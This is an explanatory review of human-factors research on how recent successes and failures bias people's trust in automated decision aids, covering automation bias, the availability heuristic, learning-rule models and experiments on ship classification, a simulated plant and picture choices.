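# How recent successes and failures bias trust in automated decision aids

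## Trust, reliance and the availability heuristic

An automated decision aid gives a person a recommendation, a classification or an alert and leaves the decision to that person. Examples include a cockpit monitor that announces an engine fault, a program that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, and a chatbot when someone asks it for a diagnosis. People who use such aids seldom know the true error rate, so they judge it from the outputs they have seen. They remember some outputs better than others, and their judgement can depend on which ones they remember. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have run experiments on these judgements for several decades and explain them partly with ideas from the psychology of memory.

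### One operator and one aid

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a simulated flight task. Each student sat alone at a screen, used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed certain points on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Forty of the 80 students also had an aid, a panel that announced these events and recommended a response. Each student faced 100 events over eight trials. The aid failed to announce six of them, and on six others it recommended a response that the map or the gauges contradicted. The students knew from their instructions that the aid could fail in either way and that the other instruments were always right.

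Reliability is the share of an aid's outputs that are correct. Skitka put it at 94% for both announcements and directives, or 88% over all events. Trust is a person's attitude that the aid will perform well when the outcome is uncertain. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines it similarly but adds that the person must also have something to lose. Experimenters usually measure trust with a rating scale.

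Reliance is what the person does, such as accepting the aid's output or leaving it unchecked. Lee and See keep it separate from trust because other factors affect whether trust leads to reliance. An operator may trust an aid and still not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because doing so takes more effort than it saves.

Calibration is the match between a person's trust, or estimate of reliability, and the aid's actual reliability. Overtrust exceeds what the aid can do, and distrust falls short of it. Lee and See add resolution, which is how finely trust distinguishes better aids from worse ones. Someone who gives nearly the same rating to an aid that is right 60% of the time and to one that is right 95% of the time has poor resolution. If a student estimates that an aid is right 80% of the time, researchers can calculate the error, but a trust rating of 5 out of 7 has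 no true value to compare it with. Researchers can therefore tell from ratings alone whether trust rose or fell, but not whether it was too high.

In Skitka's experiment, students appeared sceptical of the aid when they estimated its reliability but credulous when they used it. They guessed afterwards that it had announced about 81% of the events and that about 82% of its directives were right. Both guesses were 12 or 13 points too low, which may be partly a matter of arithmetic, since a guess about a figure near 100% has more room to err downwards than upwards. Yet the students missed, on average, 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, while students without the aid missed 0.18 of the same six. They also followed 3.92 of the aid's six wrong directives.

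Students who guessed a higher rate of wrong directives tended to make fewer errors, with correlations of −0.35 for missed events and −0.44 for wrong directives followed. The signs in Skitka's table do not support her commentary, which describes the opposite relation. Students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

### Complacency and automation bias

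Automation complacency means checking an automated system too little, so that its failures go unnoticed. One example is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, a case Lee and See recount. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Automation bias means using the aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself.

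Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not report it, as when a student overlooks a gauge in the red because no message appeared. A commission error is following wrong advice from the aid, as when a student presses the reset button because the panel recommended it, even though all the gauges read normal.

Complacency and automation bias overlap a good deal. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) treats them as different manifestations of related processes in which attention plays a central role, and finds both in experts as well as novices. Work on AI agents has since adopted the same vocabulary. The conference paper *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* applies "automation bias" to users who defer to a system's output despite having contradictory evidence.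 Relying too little on automation is also a problem. Lee and See mention paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

### The availability heuristic

None of these terms explains where an estimate of reliability comes from. One possible source is the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how frequent or probable something is by how easily instances of it come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) introduced it in *Availability*. They argued that repetition strengthens associations, so people recall common things more easily than rare ones and can take ease of recall as a sign of frequency. This usually works, but it fails when something other than frequency makes the instances easy or hard to recall.

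In one experiment, 152 people judged whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but words are much easier to think of by their first letter. Of the 152 people, 105 chose the first position for most of the letters, and the median guess for each letter was that it appeared twice as often in first place as in third. In another version of the study, paying people for accuracy made no difference.

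Another experiment is closer to the situation of someone working with an aid. Participants listened to a recording of 39 names, one every two seconds. Each list had 19 very famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. One group of listeners recalled, on average, 12.3 of the 19 very famous names and 8.4 of the 20 less famous ones. A separate group of 99 judged whether the list held more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the very famous names. An operator also receives outputs one after another without a running total and at some point has to judge how many were wrong, with memorable failures in the role of the famous names.

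Tversky and Kahneman needed the listeners who wrote down names to show that people overcounted the same class of names that people remembered best. The frequency judgements alone would have shown only that fame distorts such judgements.

Outside the laboratory, that link is often missing. An online essay, Read the Sequences' *Availability*, describes a 1978 study by Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues in which people thought homicide caused more deaths than suicide, although suicide caused twice as many. People probably talk more about murders than about suicides, which would explain the mistake, but the estimates alone do not show that this was the cause.

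Tversky and Kahneman noted that in some settings people may judge frequency with something like a mental counter instead of the availability heuristic. In long experiments on learning probabilities, people judge relative frequencies quite accurately. An operator who keeps a log of the aid's errors does not need the heuristic to judge how often the aid fails.

### Ease of recall and the number of instances recalled

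The experiment with the names left two possible explanations. Famous names came to mind more easily, but listeners also recalled about 50% more of them than of the other names. They might have based their judgement on the feeling of ease, or on having more famous names in mind. Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1990) tried to separate these explanations in *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, published in a journal in 1991.

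Their method made people recall more instances but with more difficulty. They asked students to describe either six or twelve occasions on which they had behaved assertively, or unassertively, and then to rate their own assertiveness. In pretests, most students produced eight or nine examples easily but struggled to produce more than ten. If people judge by the number of instances, recalling twelve assertive memories should make them feel more assertive than recalling six, but if they judge by ease, the struggle for the last few should make them feel less assertive. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) stress these opposite predictions, which make the design useful as a test.

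The table gives the average self-ratings, where a higher number means more assertive.

| Experiment (rating scale) | 6 assertive examples | 12 assertive examples | 6 unassertive examples | 12 unassertive examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (1–10) | 6.3 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 6.2 |
| 2 (1–9) | 5.2 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| 3, no outside explanation for the ease or difficulty (1–9) | 5.6 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
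| 3, background music as an explanation (1–9) | 3.9 | 4.8 | 5.1 | 4.0 |

In the first three rows, students who had listed twelve examples of assertive behavior rated themselves less assertive than students who had listed six. Among students who had listed examples of unassertive behavior, those who had listed twelve rated themselves more assertive than those who had listed six. Judges who rated a sample of the last examples on the longer lists in Experiment 2 found them no weaker than those on the shorter lists, so the result is not explained by students filling out the longer lists with weaker examples.

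The last row comes from Experiment 3, in which all the students heard meditation music. The experimenters told some students that the music helped people remember assertive moments, and told others that it helped people remember unassertive ones. Students who quickly found six assertive memories could attribute the ease to music that supposedly helped, and students who struggled to find twelve could attribute the difficulty to music that supposedly brought back the opposite kind. When students could explain the ease or difficulty this way, the pattern reversed and followed the number of examples. Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli (1998) draw the general lesson that recall supplies both content and a feeling of ease, and that people can reach opposite conclusions depending on which they use.

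The evidence from the assertiveness study is weaker than its fame suggests. The crossover in Experiment 1 did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, and Experiment 3 had nine or ten students per cell. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), a blog post, describes a project that repeated 12 experiments in a large, nationally representative American sample. The project reproduced every result except that of the assertiveness study.

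It is uncertain whether the feeling of ease has its own influence on judgment, but this doubt has limited consequences for decision aids. A failure from a minute ago comes to mind easily and is also more likely to be among the outputs a person recalls, so ease of recall and the number of failures recalled would both lower trust.

### Two predictions for decision aids

The heuristic implies that a recent or vivid failure will lower an operator's estimate of reliability because it comes to mind easily. Tversky and Kahneman gave the example of a driver who passes an overturned car and for a while thinks an accident more likely. They described this effect as temporary, and it should fade as the memory does. They also imagined a clinician who, when judging whether a depressed patient will attempt suicide, thinks of past patients who did, because those cases were dramatic, and forgets the many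 who did not. An operator may similarly recall the one bad alarm and none of the uneventful hours.

The heuristic also implies that people will overestimate an aid's reliability after a long run of correct outputs, because no failure comes to mind. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge an event impossible or highly unlikely when they cannot think of a way for it to happen. They cited Kates's 1962 study of flood plains, which found that managers seemed to treat the floods they had recently experienced as an upper limit on the losses worth worrying about.

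An operator can trust an aid too much at one time and too little at another, even if the aid has not changed. Suppose the aid is right 95% of the time, its failures fall at random, and the operator judges it by the last ten outputs because only those come to mind. About 60% of the time, those ten include no failures, and the operator estimates the aid's reliability at 100%. In nearly all other cases, they include one or two failures, and the estimate is 90% or 80%. Ten outputs can never give the correct estimate of 95%. Real memory does not hold exactly ten outputs, but estimates from any small sample are often too high or too low.

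A first failure, meaning the first wrong or missing output after a period in which the aid was always correct, is a good reason to lose some confidence in the aid, but the loss should be smaller the longer that period was. Suppose a person starts by treating every level of reliability as equally likely and then sees 20 correct outputs. By the rules of probability, this person should put the chance that the next output is correct at 21/22, about 95%. One failure should lower it to 21/23, about 91%. After 200 correct outputs, one failure should lower it only from 99.5% to 99.0%. The exception is a failure that signals a change, such as a broken sensor or an unfamiliar kind of case, because the old record may no longer apply.

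All this assumes that the operator finds out about the failure, since people cannot recall a failure they never noticed. Without feedback, which is information from outside the aid on whether its output was correct, the operator can mistake a wrong output for another success.

### Telling availability apart from similar effects

Several other tendencies can move trust in the same directions as availability. The most similar is the recency effect, in which people give the latest observations more weight than earlier ones. Availability is one possible cause of this pattern. Another is a delta rule, by which a person keeps a single running estimate and adjusts it after each output by a fixed fraction of the latest prediction error. The last few outputs would then have the most influence even if the person had forgotten them all. Availability can also work without recency, since a spectacular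 failure in the first week may come to mind more easily than a dull one yesterday. In a study of word pairs, Tversky and Kahneman put the same filler pairs at the start and end of the list to reduce any advantage of first and last place.

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgement under uncertainty*, listed adjustment from an anchor as a heuristic separate from availability. People use it for numerical predictions when they already have a relevant value. An experiment from their 1973 paper illustrates how early information affects an estimate. Students given five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, while others who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. An operator who anchors on a decision aid's flawless first day will lower their estimate of its reliability too little when errors come later,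 even if those errors are easy to remember.

Outcome bias is judging a decision by how it turned out rather than by what the decision maker could have known at the time. An operator shows this bias if they call a warning sensible because a fault followed, but would have called the same warning foolish if nothing had. This can happen even if they remember events correctly. Bad events may also affect trust more than good ones. A person could remember nine successes and one failure equally well, count them correctly, and still lose more trust from the failure than they gained from any one success, because the failure did harm. This would probably affect trust ratings more than estimates of how many outputs were wrong, which is a reason to collect both.

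A drop in a trust rating after an error is therefore compatible with availability, a running estimate or the greater weight of bad events. Evidence for availability itself requires measuring or manipulating recall. An experiment modelled on the one with the names could keep the number of failures fixed, make them easier to remember for some operators than for others, and ask one group to list the failures and another to estimate reliability. The failures should also occur at the same points in the sequence and have equally serious consequences. Otherwise, recency or the greater weight of bad events could explain a difference in the estimates. Asking the same people for both answers would give weaker evidence, because someone who already distrusts an aid may search their memory harder for its mistakes.

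An experimenter could also adapt the method of Schwarz and colleagues by asking operators to list either two failures or ten. Operators who judge by the number of failures should give a lower estimate of reliability after the longer list, while those who judge by ease of recall should give a higher one because the list is hard to complete. Given the failed replication, a null result would count against the feeling of ease more than against memory in general. A simpler experiment would put an unrelated task between the last output and the estimate. If a recent failure lowers the estimate because it is easy to recall, the effect should shrink as recall gets worse, whereas a running estimate could remain unchanged after the delay.

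## Ship classification and the weight of the latest output

In *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability*, Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022) asked participants to estimate an automated aid's reliability after every output. A single estimate at the end of a session would not show which outputs shaped it. The paper reports two experiments, and the same group published a very similar one separately that year. In all three, students at the University of Western Australia classified ships with the aid's help.

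### The task and the shifts in reliability

The students saw a map of the sea floor with vessels shown as small white circles. When the program highlighted a vessel, the student used a set of rules to assign it to one of six classes, such as cargo vessel, and rated their confidence. The aid then recommended a class, which the student could accept or reject. After seeing the correct class next to their own answer and the aid's, the student estimated the probability that the aid's next classification would be correct, using a slider from 0 to 100 that returned to 50 before each question. Many operators outside a laboratory never get such full feedback on every output.

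Each student took part in one of eight conditions. In seven, the aid's reliability changed at least once. The table gives its reliability in each stretch of 40 outputs, with the separately published experiment first.

| Experiment and condition | Outputs 1–40 | 41–80 | 81–120 | 121–160 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, high start | 90% | 75% | 75% | – |
| 1, low start | 60% | 75% | 75% | – |
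| 2, constant | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2, high start | 95% | 55% | 95% | 55% |
| 2, low start | 55% | 95% | 55% | 95% |
| 3, large drop | 90% | 30% | 90% | 90% |
| 3, medium drop | 90% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 3, small drop | 90% | 70% | 90% | 90% |

Nobody warned the students of the shifts. But those in the third experiment learned at the start that the aid had previously been right 90% of the time.

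On average, the estimates moved towards the true reliability but never fully caught up with it. After a stretch of low reliability, students gave lower estimates even when the aid was performing well again. The slider may account for part of the shortfall, because a person who starts from 50 each time and does not drag it far enough will report too low a figure for an aid that is right 90% of the time.

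Students' estimates were much higher just after the aid had been right than just after it had been wrong. In these experiments that was a mistake, though the students had no way of knowing it. The experimenters had fixed the number of errors in each block of eight or ten vessels, so an error made the next output in the block more likely to be right. In a block of ten with one error, for example, an aid that was wrong about the first vessel was certain to be right about the other nine, but if it was right about the first, its chance of being right about the second was eight in nine.

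The students' estimates of the aid's reliability did not fully determine whether they accepted its advice. Hutchinson and colleagues found that students were more likely to accept the advice when they thought the aid was more reliable than their own classifications. A student who has lost some confidence in the aid may therefore keep accepting its advice if they have even less confidence in themselves. Experience of low reliability also caused estimates and acceptance to diverge, so measuring one is a poor substitute for measuring the other.

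### A fixed record and a running estimate

A Bayesian who believes that the aid has a single, unchanging reliability needs only two counts, the correct outputs and the wrong ones. The estimate is

(p + number of correct outputs) / (p + q + number of all outputs),

where p and q are the imaginary successes and failures with which the person starts. Setting both to 1 treats every level of reliability as equally likely beforehand and gives the 21/22 of the earlier example with 20 correct outputs. Under this rule every output counts the same, however old it is, and the order of the outputs makes no difference.

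A person who follows the delta rule keeps no counts. After each output they compute

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate),

where the outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong. The difference in brackets is the prediction error, and α, the learning rate, is the fraction of it by which the estimate moves.

Suppose a person's estimate is 0.75 and their learning rate is 0.2. One error lowers the estimate by a fifth, to 0.60, and five correct outputs then raise it to 0.68, 0.74, 0.80, 0.84 and 0.87. Over these six outputs, the estimate falls by 15 percentage points and then rises by 27. A Bayesian who has seen 30 successes in 40 outputs also starts at 0.75, but the same error lowers their estimate only to 30/41, or 0.73, and the five successes raise it to 35/46, or 0.76.

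If the five successes come before the error, the Bayesian again ends at 0.76, since the counts are the same. The person with the running estimate climbs to 0.92 and then falls to 0.73. The same six outputs can therefore leave this person at either 0.87 or 0.73, depending only on when the error occurs.

Applying the delta rule repeatedly produces a weighted average of past outputs, with older outputs weighted less. At a learning rate of 0.2, the latest output has 20% of the weight, the one before it has 16%, and the last ten together have 89%, whether or not the person remembers them.

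### Eight models and 240 students

In 2024, members of the same group tested which rule best described the students. They excluded 20 people who did not seem to engage with the question, for example because they left the slider at 50 more than half the time. They then fitted eight models separately to the estimates of each of the remaining 240 people. The models included the delta rule, the Bayesian model with a fixed record, and a baseline with no learning.

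In the two-speed delta rule, a person keeps two running estimates of the aid's accuracy, one slow and one fast. The person normally reports the slow one but switches to the fast one when the two differ by more than a threshold, since a large gap suggests that the aid has changed. For the condition that began at 95%, the average fitted values were 0.03 for the slow learning rate, 0.35 for the fast one and 0.30 for the threshold. If both estimates stand at 0.95 when the aid makes an error, the slow one falls to 0.92 and the fast one to 0.62. The gap is just over 0.30, so the person reports 62%. One correct output then lifts the fast estimate to 0.75, the gap shrinks to 0.17, and the person goes back to reporting 92%.

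The same error has a much smaller effect when the starting point is slightly lower. If both estimates start at 0.90, they differ by 0.29 after one error, and the person reports 87%. A second consecutive error widens the gap and lowers the report to 38%. These figures use averages over students and may not fit any individual, but they illustrate how the same person can react little to an error on one occasion and sharply on another.

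In the step-change model, people keep their estimate until the evidence against it becomes strong. They then decide that the aid has changed, disregard everything from before the change and start a new estimate. They may later decide that the aid had not changed.

The remaining three models assume that people draw on particular memories. In one, people judge by a single past output, and are more likely to recall a recent one. In another, they use either the latest output or the average of all outputs so far. In the last, called contingent sampling, they look for earlier occasions when the aid had just produced the same short sequence, such as a success followed by an error, and expect whatever came next.

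The researchers compared the models using the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Summed over students, the two-speed delta rule scored best in seven of the eight conditions. In the eighth, which alternated between 55% and 95% starting from the low level, the recall of a single output scored best. Without one student who gave unusual answers, the two-speed rule scored best there too.

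The ordinary delta rule usually ranked second or third. When fitted with a single learning rate, it understated the effect of the latest output. A rate high enough to capture that effect fit the slow changes over many blocks poorly.

The Bayesian model that assumes the aid's reliability is fixed did badly in almost every condition. It scored worse than the no-learning baseline even when reliability stayed at 75% throughout. The model's assumption was correct in that condition, so the students' recency effect there cannot have been a response to actual changes in reliability, though they may have suspected that the aid was changing.

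These totals don't show the large differences between people. For 83% of the students, one model was clearly better than the other seven. For each model, the table gives the lowest and highest share of these students that it described best in any condition.

| Model | Lowest share | Highest share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two-speed delta rule | 17% | 48% |
| Ordinary delta rule | 5% | 22% |
| Step-change | 4% | 37% |
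| Recall of one output, recent ones favoured | 0% | 26% |
| Latest output or overall average | 0% | 17% |
| Contingent sampling | 0% | 4% |
| Bayesian with a fixed record | 0% | 9% |
| No learning | 4% | 47% |

In the small-drop condition, reliability fell from 90% to 70% for 40 outputs and then recovered. Among students with a clear result in that condition, 47% gave estimates that showed no sign of learning, compared with 4% in the large-drop condition.

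The slider's design may affect which model fits better. In earlier experiments that supported the step-change model, the slider stayed where the participant had last put it, so leaving an estimate unchanged took no effort. Hutchinson and colleagues reset it to 50 each time to make students give a fresh answer. This probably produced more small changes, which favour the delta rule.

People also often leave their estimates unchanged when they work with newer AI systems. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people each received ten AI answers on each of three kinds of task: grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each answer, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future. Of the 7,200 estimates, 67.3% were identical to the one before. Participants were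 more likely to change their estimate when the outcome was further from what they had expected. Among the estimates that did change, the difference between a success and a failure was about 19 points, close to the learning rate of 0.2 in the example above.

A person who gives the same report twice may have learned nothing, or may have moved by two points and not bothered to say so. But Biswas and colleagues found that people who never changed a report were no better calibrated at the end of a task than at the start, with an average error of 29.5 points both times. Everyone else's average error fell from 30.5 points to 21.1.

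The same reanalysis gives a reason to be cautious about assigning individuals labels such as "step-change" or "delta rule". Biswas and colleagues simulated series of ten outputs from known models and checked whether their fitting method identified the model that produced each series. It did so in 60% of cases for a model with no updating, but in only 4% to 16% of cases for four of the others. The ship experiments had 120 or 160 outputs per person, so their labels rest on much more data, but the best model for each person is still only the best of eight candidates.

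### Memory sampling and availability

Of these models, recall of a single output is closest to the availability heuristic. A person gives a high estimate if the output they remember was correct and a low one if it was an error. Averaged over many occasions, their estimates resemble those from the delta rule, because the chance of recalling an output equals its weight in the running estimate. But after the same history, someone with a running estimate would give roughly the same figure each time, while someone who recalls one output would jump between extremes.

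The two-speed delta rule described the data better than the single-output model in seven conditions. The single-output model did better in one condition, but only because of a single student. In two conditions of the second experiment, it was the best description for about a quarter of the students with a clear result, but even for them it missed trends in the data.

This counts against one narrow version of availability. In the model, a person recalls only one output at a time. If people recalled many outputs and averaged them, the model's predictions would be almost the same as the delta rule's. Recall in the model also depends only on an output's age. But fame made names easier to recall in Tversky and Kahneman's work, and an absurd misclassification of a ship might likewise be remembered long after an ordinary one was forgotten. Nobody asked the students which errors they remembered.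 They also gave each estimate with the latest output still on the screen, so they had no time to forget it.

The experiments are good evidence that the latest output influences estimates of reliability too much, but they do not settle what role memory plays. The two-speed rule has better support in the current data.

### Streaks and rare failures

Whether people keep a running estimate or rely on a small sample of memories, a streak of correct outputs makes them overconfident. An aid that fails at random once in 100 outputs has about an 82% chance of getting 20 in a row right (0.99^20). If it fails once in ten outputs, the chance is about 12%. But over 160 outputs, the length of the second and third ship experiments, even the less reliable aid has a better than 90% chance of at least one such streak.

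Twenty correct outputs in a row are nearly seven times as likely to come from the better aid as from the worse one, but they cannot establish that an aid hardly ever fails. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence takes about 300 correct outputs without an error. After 20 correct outputs, someone who starts at 0.75 and uses the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.2 estimates the aid's reliability at 0.997, while a Bayesian who starts with 30 successes in 40 outputs estimates it at only 0.83.

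The delta rule also explains how a person can overestimate a very reliable aid most of the time and occasionally underestimate it. Suppose again that the aid fails once in 100 outputs and the learning rate is 0.2. Each failure cuts an estimate near 100% to about 80%, and the estimate needs 14 correct outputs to rise back above the aid's true reliability of 99%. The last 14 outputs are all correct 87% of the time, so the person overestimates the aid 87% of the time and underestimates it the other 13%, sometimes by almost 20 points.

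Research on risky choice has found a similar neglect of rare events. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), distinguished decisions from description, in which a person reads the odds, as on a medicine leaflet, from decisions from experience, in which a person has only their own past encounters to go on, as when deciding whether to back up a hard drive. People tend to overweight rare events when they read the odds, and to act as if they underweighted them when they learn from experience.

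The reversal appears when people choose repeatedly between losing 1 point for certain and taking a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, which have the same expected loss. People who have only read the description tend to prefer the certain loss, but after fewer than five rounds with feedback they come to prefer the gamble. By then, most have probably not seen the large loss, since there is an 81% chance that it doesn't occur in four rounds.

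Researchers disagree about how much of the effect such luck explains. Barron and Ursino (2013) recount the dispute in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*. Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that the discrepancy comes from sampling error, because small samples often contain fewer rare events than the true odds imply. Hertwig and colleagues considered the effect a real feature of decisions from experience that needs its own theory. If sampling error is the whole explanation, an operator who has watched several hundred outputs from a decision aid should have learned the risk of a rare failure. But if people also discount rare events they have seen, long experience will not be enough.

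The ship experiments cannot settle this for decision aids because the aid was wrong at least 5% of the time in every condition, so every student saw several failures. The studies of risky choice also measured what people chose, and someone may know the odds of a rare failure and still act as if it would not happen.

Neither set of experiments contains evidence that a long streak of correct outputs makes operators feel that a failure is "due", as gamblers sometimes expect black after a run of red. In the ship task, a correct output raised the next estimate on average, and an error lowered it. Anyone who had noticed that each block contained a fixed number of errors would have been right to do the reverse. Contingent sampling, which allows for this kind of learning, had the worst score of all eight models in every condition. In the data of Biswas and colleagues, the reports that changed also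 tended to follow the outcome. A few individuals may still have expected failures to be due, since averages would hide them. A direct test would compare estimates after five, ten and twenty correct outputs in a row and look for a decline.

### When recent outputs deserve more weight

Giving more weight to an aid's recent outputs is a mistake if its reliability never changes, but the reliability of many aids does change. A system that proposes how to keep aircraft apart can become less reliable when the weather changes, sensors become noisy, and an attacker may tamper with the software. The older results then reflect how the aid used to perform, and an operator who weighs them as heavily as recent ones will adapt too slowly.

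In the medium-drop condition of the third experiment, the aid's reliability falls from 90% to 50% after 40 outputs. A Bayesian who weights every output equally has seen 36 successes by then. Ten outputs later, with five more successes, the Bayesian still estimates reliability at 41/50, or 82%, and after all 40 outputs at 50% reliability, the estimate is 70%. Someone who starts with an estimate of 90% and uses the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.2 will, on average, estimate 54% after the first ten of those outputs.

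An estimate that adjusts this quickly is also noisy. At the same learning rate, the estimate for an aid that stays at 90% has a standard deviation of about ten percentage points, the same as an average over nine outputs. A lower rate would make the estimate steadier but slower to reflect a real change.

*Balancing New Against Old Information* (2016) describes a simulation of this trade-off in which a learner estimates the mean of a distribution from one sample at a time, and the mean may jump without warning. A rule that gave surprising new samples more weight made smaller errors than a delta rule with any fixed learning rate. A delta rule designed to approximate the best Bayesian solution did better still. The slowness in the example above therefore comes from assuming that reliability never changes, not from Bayesian reasoning itself. The two-speed rule crudely achieves a similar effect,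 because surprising outputs make its two estimates diverge and bring the fast one into use.

Students in the second experiment whose aid shifted every 40 outputs had good reason to discount what had happened 50 outputs earlier. Letting one output count for a third or more of the estimate was much harder to justify, yet the average fast learning rate was between 0.31 and 0.44 in six of the eight conditions. The students did not know how often the aid would change, which partly excuses the heavy weight they gave to the latest output.

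Small changes are hard to detect at any learning rate. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, analysed an experiment in which 60 people checked an aid for finding scratches on smartphone screens. In training, the aid was right either 75% or 90% of the time. Over the next 100 outputs, its reliability stayed the same or was 5 or 10 percentage points lower, and participants pressed a button when they first judged that it had got worse. Unlike the students in the ship task, they were told to watch for a decline.

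Tan and colleagues calculated how far an aid's reliability had to fall for a participant to have a 50% chance of having reported a decline after a given number of outputs. For the aid that began at 90%, the required fall was 9.7 percentage points after 40 outputs and 4.6 after 100. For the aid that began at 75%, it was 10.1 points after 40 outputs and 2.5 after 100. Their figures for 20 outputs, 15.7 and 18.2 points, are extrapolations, since no fall in the experiment exceeded 10 points.

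The fitted model suggests that the final threshold was lower for the 75% aid because participants were readier to report a decline, not because they noticed one more easily. Those who had trained with the 90% aid were slower to report a small decline but raised far fewer false alarms. When reliability had not fallen at all, a typical participant had a 9% chance of reporting a decline by the end with the 90% aid, compared with 31% with the 75% aid. Reports also rose more steeply with the size of the fall for the 90% aid, which is consistent with ten extra errors standing out more clearly against a better record. Over 100 outputs, the number of errors varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 3 for an aid that is right 90% of the time and 4.3 for one that is right 75% of the time.

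## A memory test and the size of trust changes

The students who classified ships estimated how often their aid was right. Other experimenters have asked people to rate their trust after every trial and measured how far one success or failure moves the rating. Lee and Moray published an influential experiment of this kind in 1992.

### Pump faults in a simulated plant

Lee and Moray's participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could control by hand or leave on automatic. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), they completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, with a pump fault on trial 26 and another on trial 40. After each trial, they rated their trust on a ten-point scale. Trust rose gradually while the pumps worked and fell sharply after each fault.

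The faulty pump did not simply stop. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, a US Air Force report that adapts the experiment to fighter cockpits, explain that it missed the operator's setting by an average of 15%, 20%, 30% or 35%. Lee and Moray coded these sizes as 1 to 4 and fitted an equation to the ratings:

trust now = 0.570 × previous trust − 0.740 × present fault + 0.296 × previous fault + 0.062 × present performance − 0.013 × previous performance,

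where performance runs from 0 to 100. The first term resembles the delta rule, since 57% of the old rating carries over.

Suppose a fault of size 4 lasts for one trial and leaves performance unchanged. According to the equation, trust is 2.96 points lower on that trial than it would otherwise have been, 0.50 lower on the next and 0.29 lower on the one after. If the fault also cuts performance by 20 points for that trial, the three losses are 4.20, 0.95 and 0.54. In both cases, most of the drop in trust occurs on the trial with the fault, but some persists afterward. Lee (1992) also reported that the effects of faults spread over several trials, in the doctoral thesis *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, whose first experiment appears to be the same one.

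The experiment cannot show whether failures still affect trust more than successes do when failures are common, because faults occurred at only two points in the schedule. A second limitation is that the instructions asked participants to assess the plant's performance by its predictability, its dependability, their faith in it and their trust in it. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) points out that this wording may have tied the ratings more closely to performance.

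### Forty picture choices

Yang, Schemanske and Searle used an aid that failed far more often. Their 75 participants looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each, then spent four minutes writing down what they knew about four famous people, which made the pictures harder to remember. In each of 40 trials, they then saw two pictures, chose the one they thought they had seen before and rated their confidence. The aid then recommended one of the pictures, and they made a final choice.

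The program told them whether that final choice was correct, which also revealed whether the aid had been right, since there were only two pictures to choose from. They then rated their trust in the aid on a line from no trust to complete trust, and the researchers converted each rating to a score from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the participant. Participants knew that it was imperfect but not exactly how reliable it was.

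The table gives the average change in trust from one trial to the next. The standard deviation measures how much participants differed.

| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Participants | Average change | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 71 | +1.9 | 1.3 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 72 | +1.6 | 1.7 |
| Right | Right | Right | 73 | +1.2 | 1.0 |
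| Right | Wrong | Right | 63 | −3.7 | 4.4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 68 | −4.2 | 4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 63 | −5.0 | 4.6 |

Two further combinations were too rare to analyse. Only one participant switched from a wrong answer to the right one against the aid's advice, and only five gave up a right answer that the aid had supported.

As Yang and colleagues had predicted, correct advice raised trust, and wrong advice lowered it by more. They compared cases that differed only in whether the advice was correct. When both of the participant's own answers were wrong, wrong advice lowered trust by 4.2 points and correct advice raised it by 1.6. When both were right, trust fell by 3.7 points after wrong advice and rose by 1.2 after correct advice. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001), so failures changed trust more than successes did, even with aids that were wrong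 in up to 12 of the 40 trials.

Participants' reactions varied much more after failures than after successes. The standard deviations for wrong advice are about as large as the average drops in rating, so some people barely lowered their rating after an error while others took off ten points or more. The researchers removed values more than three standard deviations from the mean, which may have hidden a few extreme reactions.

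The test measured memory of the pictures, not of the aid's errors. Like the ship experiments, it therefore cannot distinguish the availability heuristic from a running estimate.

### Outcome bias and the contrast effect

Yang and colleagues illustrate outcome bias with two imaginary patients whom a diagnostic system wrongly rates at very low risk of colon cancer. One insists on a colonoscopy anyway, and doctors remove the cancerous growths in time. The other cannot afford a colonoscopy and soon learns that he has cancer. People may judge the system more harshly in the second case, even though it made the same mistake in both.

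The picture test contained a milder version of this comparison. Among participants whose first answer was right, wrong advice lowered trust by 5.0 points if the final answer was wrong, but by only 3.7 points if it was still right, meaning the error had done no harm (p = 0.01).

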